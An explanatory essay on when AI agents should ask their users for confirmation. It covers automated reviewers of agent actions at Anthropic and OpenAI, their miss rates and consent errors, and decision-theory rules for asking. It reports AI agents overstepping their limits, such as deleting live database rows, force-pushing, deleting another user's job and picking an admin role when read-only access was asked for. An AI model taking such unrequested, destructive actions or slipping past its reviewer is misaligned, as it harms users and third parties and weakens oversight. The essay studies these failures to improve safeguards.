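The testers had less reason to pay attention than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A programmer with a month of unsaved work on the same computer would have more to lose. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

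It is also unclear how far the results apply outside programming. People may be much better at checking a short message in plain language than the fiftieth line of code. A shell command can be hard to read even for someone who is trying, whereas a manager can see that her own invitation has the wrong date. The students who wanted to review their agent's email to a professor could also contribute context that the agent might have missed.

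#### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

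These users had real projects at stake, so the main objection to the experiment does not apply here. But they chose which mode to use, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would be expected to cause more harm whoever reviewed it. The percentages also do not measure how common such harm is overall, because Anthropic examined only sessions that its systems had already flagged.

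### Can another model do the checking?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the automated reviewer worked at its launch in March 2026. The reviewer first ran each action through a quick yes-or-no filter that leaned towards blocking. If the filter flagged an action, the reviewer checked it again, this time with reasoning before the decision.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower review reduced mistaken blocks to 0.4%, about 800 fewer per 10,000 actions, but raised the share of missed overreaching actions to 17%, roughly five more of the 52.

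The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, these were actions Claude had tried to take in real work, so they are probably a better guide to ordinary overreach than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to one more attempt and doesn't interrupt the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

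#### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly given permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

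Sol made the same kind of mistake with the virtual machines. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing system, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic designed its reviewer to block this by telling it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. OpenAI found that its models tended to assume such choices were authorised unless the user said otherwise.

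The reviewer needs to consider what the user consented to as well as how dangerous an action is. Anthropic tested a version that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore gives the reviewer the user's messages as well as the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations because they made the reviewer's judgements worse.

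Telling the reviewer more about what an action would affect can also help. Anthropic later gave it information such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. The share of these actions that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. The added information makes it easier to tell how much damage an action could do, but it doesn't show what a user meant by "clean up".

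The reviewer does catch some mismatches between a request and an action. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked it. This mismatch was easier to see than one involving a request to "clean up", which doesn't clearly exclude anything, because "read-only" clearly excludes full control.

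OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own reviewer, which generally did well but was slightly weaker when the authorisation was ambiguous. To test it, OpenAI took real sessions of employees using dots and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed. Some edits removed the part of a message that had given permission, without necessarily changing the action itself. The test had 30 cases in each of six categories.

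#### When should a person still decide?

Anthropic says the reviewer, with its 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but may be a step backwards for those who had carefully read every request. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

An automated reviewer can't fully replace confirmation from the principal, because it can judge whether the principal has already given permission but can't give permission on the principal's behalf. If the manager hasn't decided whether to spend $600 on a projector, the decision is still hers to make even when the reviewer finds nothing dangerous about the purchase.

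This limitation matters more as automated review spreads beyond programming. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The published test results are for Claude Code, but people also use Claude to send email. An automated reviewer may now have to decide whether "answer questions about the dinner" allows an agent to tell a colleague about a friend's cancer treatment. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from this kind of judgement about consent.

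## When is asking worth what it costs?

A confirmation request takes up the principal's time even when nothing is wrong. If the manager's agent asks about an order that is exactly what she wanted, she still has to stop what she was doing, read the request and answer it. Asking is worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would have been worse than the interruptions.

Decision theorists have studied choices like this since the 1950s as problems about the value of information, which is how much someone can expect to gain by learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to ask a question partway through a task as a special case of these problems.

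### A rule for a single action

Let p be the probability that the principal doesn't want the action, and L the loss if the agent takes it anyway. An agent that acts without asking then causes an average loss of pL.

Asking costs c, which is mostly the principal's time. If the action is unwanted, the principal notices and stops it with probability d. Some unwanted actions still get through, so the average cost of asking is

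c + p(1 − d)L

Asking is the better choice when this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves

pdL > c

A large possible loss is therefore not enough to justify a question. p is close to zero if the user has plainly requested the action, and d is close to zero if the user approves everything. The rule also assumes that the principal never refuses an action by mistake. If that happens often, c should include the resulting losses.

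The loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how soon they notice:

L = D + uR + (1 − u)H

D is the damage done before anyone notices. With probability u, someone notices within the reversal window and undoes the action, which adds R to the loss. Otherwise the action stands, which adds H.

An action that is hard to undo has a low u or a high R. A binding act can raise H, because the principal may have to keep an unwanted promise. It can also raise R if the counterparty charges for a release. Harm to third parties should be counted in D and H, but whoever estimates the loss may forget to include it.

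Suppose the agent is about to edit a budget file, order an $80 speaker that costs $5 to return, and email a client. Let p be 0.05, d be 0.5 and c be $0.25, which is about 30 seconds of someone's time at $30 an hour. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Action | D | u | R | H | L | pdL if d = 0.5 | pdL if d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | $0 | 0.95 | $0.50 | $50 | $2.98 | $0.07 | $0.02 |
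| Place a refundable order | $0 | 0.8 | $5 | $80 | $20 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| Email a client | $100 | 0 | None possible | $200 | $300 | $7.50 | $2.04 |

When d is 0.5, asking about the file would save 7 cents on average and cost 25 cents, so the agent should edit the file without asking. It should ask about the order and the email.

Most of the order's $20 expected loss ($16) comes from the one-in-five chance that the manager doesn't notice the mistake before the return period ends. If a reminder raised u to 0.95, L would fall to $8.75 and asking would save only 22 cents. The agent could then place the order without asking, as long as it reminded her.

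The last column uses 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that human testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, asking about the order is no longer worthwhile, but asking about the email still is. An order for a speaker is easier to check than a shell command, so the manager would probably catch a larger share of unwanted orders. Asking about the order is worthwhile as long as the manager would catch at least one unwanted order in four.

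The agent should ask people less often if they pay less attention, because asking them is less useful. But there are ways to raise d. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some products ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user more or less guessing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that the prompt should show whether the action is recoverable. For the speaker, the prompt could include one line giving the return deadline and the postage.

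#### Similar rules in recent research

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes much the same comparison for a robot that has failed at something and can either attempt a repair or ask a person first. With the paper's example costs, if the robot diagnoses the fault correctly 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 if it attempts the repair and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should attempt the repair.

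The accuracy below which the robot should ask falls sharply as the cost of a question rises. It is 82% at a cost of 1, 59% at 3 and 24% at 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. Unlike the simpler rule above, this calculation allows for people who give the wrong answer.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply a rule of this kind to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Before each question, the model estimated how much the answer would improve its decision, and asked only if the improvement outweighed the burden of asking. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

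One of those alternatives, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, ignores the stakes. In the tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal, so being 90% sure might be enough for the animal but not for the disease. The questions were about missing facts, but the same trade-off applies to asking for permission.

### What does one more question cost?

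The 25 cents covers only the time it takes to answer. A question can also delay answers to other questions and can make the principal less attentive to them.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model the delay for several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. If two agents can't proceed until they hear from a manager who is available half the time, the agent that goes second waits two extra periods on average. So an agent can't work out the total delay its question will cause without knowing who else is waiting.

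The order in which the person should answer also depends on the whole queue. In one example, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance that its answer will be found in existing records, while task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. If those are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's answer will probably be found in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. In simulations, a method that accounted for these effects cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

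If the manager's d fell from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, much as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment, a question about the client email would save $2.55 on average early in the day but only 75 cents later. That $1.80 loss works out to 3.6 cents for each of the 50 questions. If ten such emails were still to come, each earlier question would have cost her 36 cents in lost attention, more than the value of the time she spent answering it.

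### When waiting is better than asking

So far the agent has either acted or asked straight away. It could also wait until it knows more.

Suppose a function room for the dinner costs $300, with no refund. It is worth $400 to the manager if her team is free that evening and nothing if they aren't. There is an 80% chance that they are free, and they will tell her tonight. If the agent books now, the expected gain is 0.8 × $400 − $300, or $20. If it waits for the replies and books only if the team is free, the expected gain is 0.8 × $100, or $80. Even with a 10% chance that someone else takes the room overnight, the expected gain from waiting is still $72.

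Asking the manager this afternoon wouldn't help, because she doesn't know either. Under the rule, d would be zero, so the agent would book the room without asking. But it should wait for the replies before booking or asking.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same problem for wilderness land. Building on it destroys the wilderness permanently, but someone who waits can still build later, when they know more about what it was worth. The OECD credits them and Henry (1974) with the concept of quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

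Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this from the option value used in investment theory, which measures the net value of waiting. In the function room example, an agent that waited overnight and learned nothing would expect to gain $18, which is $2 less than if it hadn't waited, because it might lose the room. The replies raise the expected gain to $72, so they are worth $54. Subtracting the $2 cost of delay gives a net gain from waiting of $52.

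If the room were refundable, the agent could book it now and cancel tonight. It would expect to gain $80, with no risk of losing the room to someone else. Waiting is better only because the booking is irreversible and useful information is coming. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that in a simple choice between developing land and leaving it alone, this option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. If the agent has no prospect of learning anything, holding off only delays the manager.

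### What the rule can miss

#### Other people's losses

An agent working for the manager may count only her losses. If it is about to mention her friend's illness to a colleague, the embarrassment might be a $5 loss to her, and asking first would save about 12 cents on average. If the agent also counted a $500 loss to the friend, asking would save more than $12.

Adding $500 to L makes the agent ask the manager, but the friend still has no say. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that people affected by an agent they didn't delegate to need notice, a way to contest its actions and an institution accountable for them.

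The rule also leaves out the principal's interest in making her own commitments. An agent that always knew which restaurant the manager would choose would have a p of zero and would never ask. One could count the loss of that choice as part of L, but it is hard to see how to measure it.

#### The agent's own estimate

The agent usually has to estimate p itself, and its estimate is likely to be worst when it has misunderstood the request. An agent that takes "clean up my desktop" to mean "delete everything" may think there is almost no chance that the user will object.

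A small error in the agent's estimate can also change whether it asks. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the order is unwanted when the true figure is 5%, it will expect a question to save only 10 cents and won't ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* points out that the decision should depend on the agent's own accuracy, not the accuracy of the best available method. A weak agent should therefore ask about problems that a stronger one could safely handle alone.

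#### Rare disasters and small losses

Suppose a command has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a $1 million customer database. The average loss is $100, and with d at 0.5 a question would save $50 on average, so the agent should ask every time. But the manager would then see 9,999 harmless requests for every dangerous one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which their oversight matters most. If so, d would be lowest when L is highest. The average loss also doesn't reflect the possibility that the company might not survive losing the database. A tested backup of the database would be much more useful than another question.

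At the other extreme, the rule allows small losses to add up without limit. Each file edit in the example carries an average loss of about 15 cents, too little to ask about. A hundred edits carry an average loss of nearly $15, but an agent that considers them one at a time won't ask about any of them.

### Fixed lists or case-by-case judgement?

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide avoids these estimates by listing the actions that always need confirmation. A list makes it easy to predict when an agent will ask, and the agent can't justify skipping a confirmation by deciding that p is low. But the list treats actions of the same kind alike, so an agent that follows it will ask before buying a $3 notebook as well as before buying a non-refundable ticket, although confirming the notebook is hardly worth 30 seconds of the manager's time.

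The rule itself supports using a list for the most serious actions. For the client email, with d at 0.5, asking is worthwhile if there is more than a one in 600 chance that the email is unwanted. The agent would need to be more than 99.8% sure to skip the question, and there is little reason to trust an agent to tell 99.8% from 99%, so it may as well always ask. For the file edit, asking is worthwhile only if p is above about 17%, so even a rough estimate will usually give the right answer.

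Judgement is most useful for actions that fall between routine and consequential, such as refundable orders, where whether to ask depends on the return terms and on what the user said. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends scaling the check to the action's impact. Low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval.

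A list could also be less crude if its rules depended on an action's terms instead of its name. "Ask before any purchase that can't be returned for less than $10" is still a fixed rule, and software that can read the shop's terms can enforce it.

### Alternatives to asking each time

#### Pre-approval and spending caps

Pre-approval lets the principal answer once for many actions, while they are already thinking about the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a broad form of it with 113 people who had no professional software background. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group approved every action individually and another relied on automated review. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"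 for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The standing rules cut the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but total time spent wasn't reliably lower once Yan included the time needed to set the rules. The group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that approved actions one at a time and 14.5 points below automated review.

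People rarely used the rules to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went through ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when asked. It isn't clear why people approved more when they had written the rules, since the three designs differed in several ways.

People are understandably reluctant to choose "allow" when "spend money" covers everything from stamps to a car. A spending cap, like the one in OpenAI's London booking example, narrows the permission, and the rule gives one way to choose the amount. With p at 0.05, d at 0.5 and c at 25 cents, a question is worth asking only if the loss is more than $10, so the manager could let the agent make purchases under $10 without asking. She would also need a cap on the total, or the agent could spend $800 on a hundred purchases of $8 each.

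#### Grouping requests

Grouping actions for review helps when small losses add up. If the manager reviewed the hundred file edits together and noticed half the mistakes, she would save about $7.44, which would justify nearly 15 minutes of her time. She might notice fewer mistakes in a long list. But if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a misread date format, the first few lines could reveal all of them.

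Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan at once, but the plan may leave out a detail that would make the user object to a later step.

For long tasks, the agent can also space out its checks with the user. *When Should Users Check?* used a model to schedule these checks, weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find a mistake later and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this schedule to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model assumes that the agent can redo the faulty steps, so it suits editing photos better than emailing clients.

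#### Delayed sending

An agent can also queue a message, tell the manager and send it an hour later unless she objects. If there is a 40% chance that she checks the queue in time, and she would then notice half of the unwanted messages, the delay would stop one unwanted message in five. For the client email, the delay would save $3 on average, compared with $7.50 for asking, so asking is still better. For a message with a possible loss of $10, asking only breaks even, while the delay saves 10 cents and doesn't require an answer. The delay saves nothing if she is asleep or in a meeting.

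#### Searching first

Before it asks, an agent can look for the answer in old emails or orders. Wang and colleagues found that it should sometimes search and ask at the same time, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer first. In one example, allowing withdrawal lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though it raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. That chance rose because the agent no longer waited for its search to fail before asking.

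Searching is a better way for an agent to find facts than to confirm permission. The agent may learn from last year's emails which restaurant the manager prefers, but not whether she has agreed to pay this year's deposit.

#### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An automated reviewer can decide which requests reach the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one OpenAI uses for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex then finds a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stops to ask the user in three. If each question costs 25 cents of the user's time, asking about all 720 actions would cost $180,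 while asking about three costs 75 cents.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved, and rejected 90.3% of artificial examples in which the agent had gone too far. If it did equally well on 1,000 actions, 50 of them unwanted, it would flag about 45 of the unwanted actions and about nine of the others. If the agent asked the principal only about flagged actions, more than four in five questions would deserve a refusal, compared with one in 20 if it asked about everything. The principal would therefore have more reason to read each question. About five unwanted actions would still go ahead unasked, so the agent should continue to ask directly about anything that could do as much harm as the client email.
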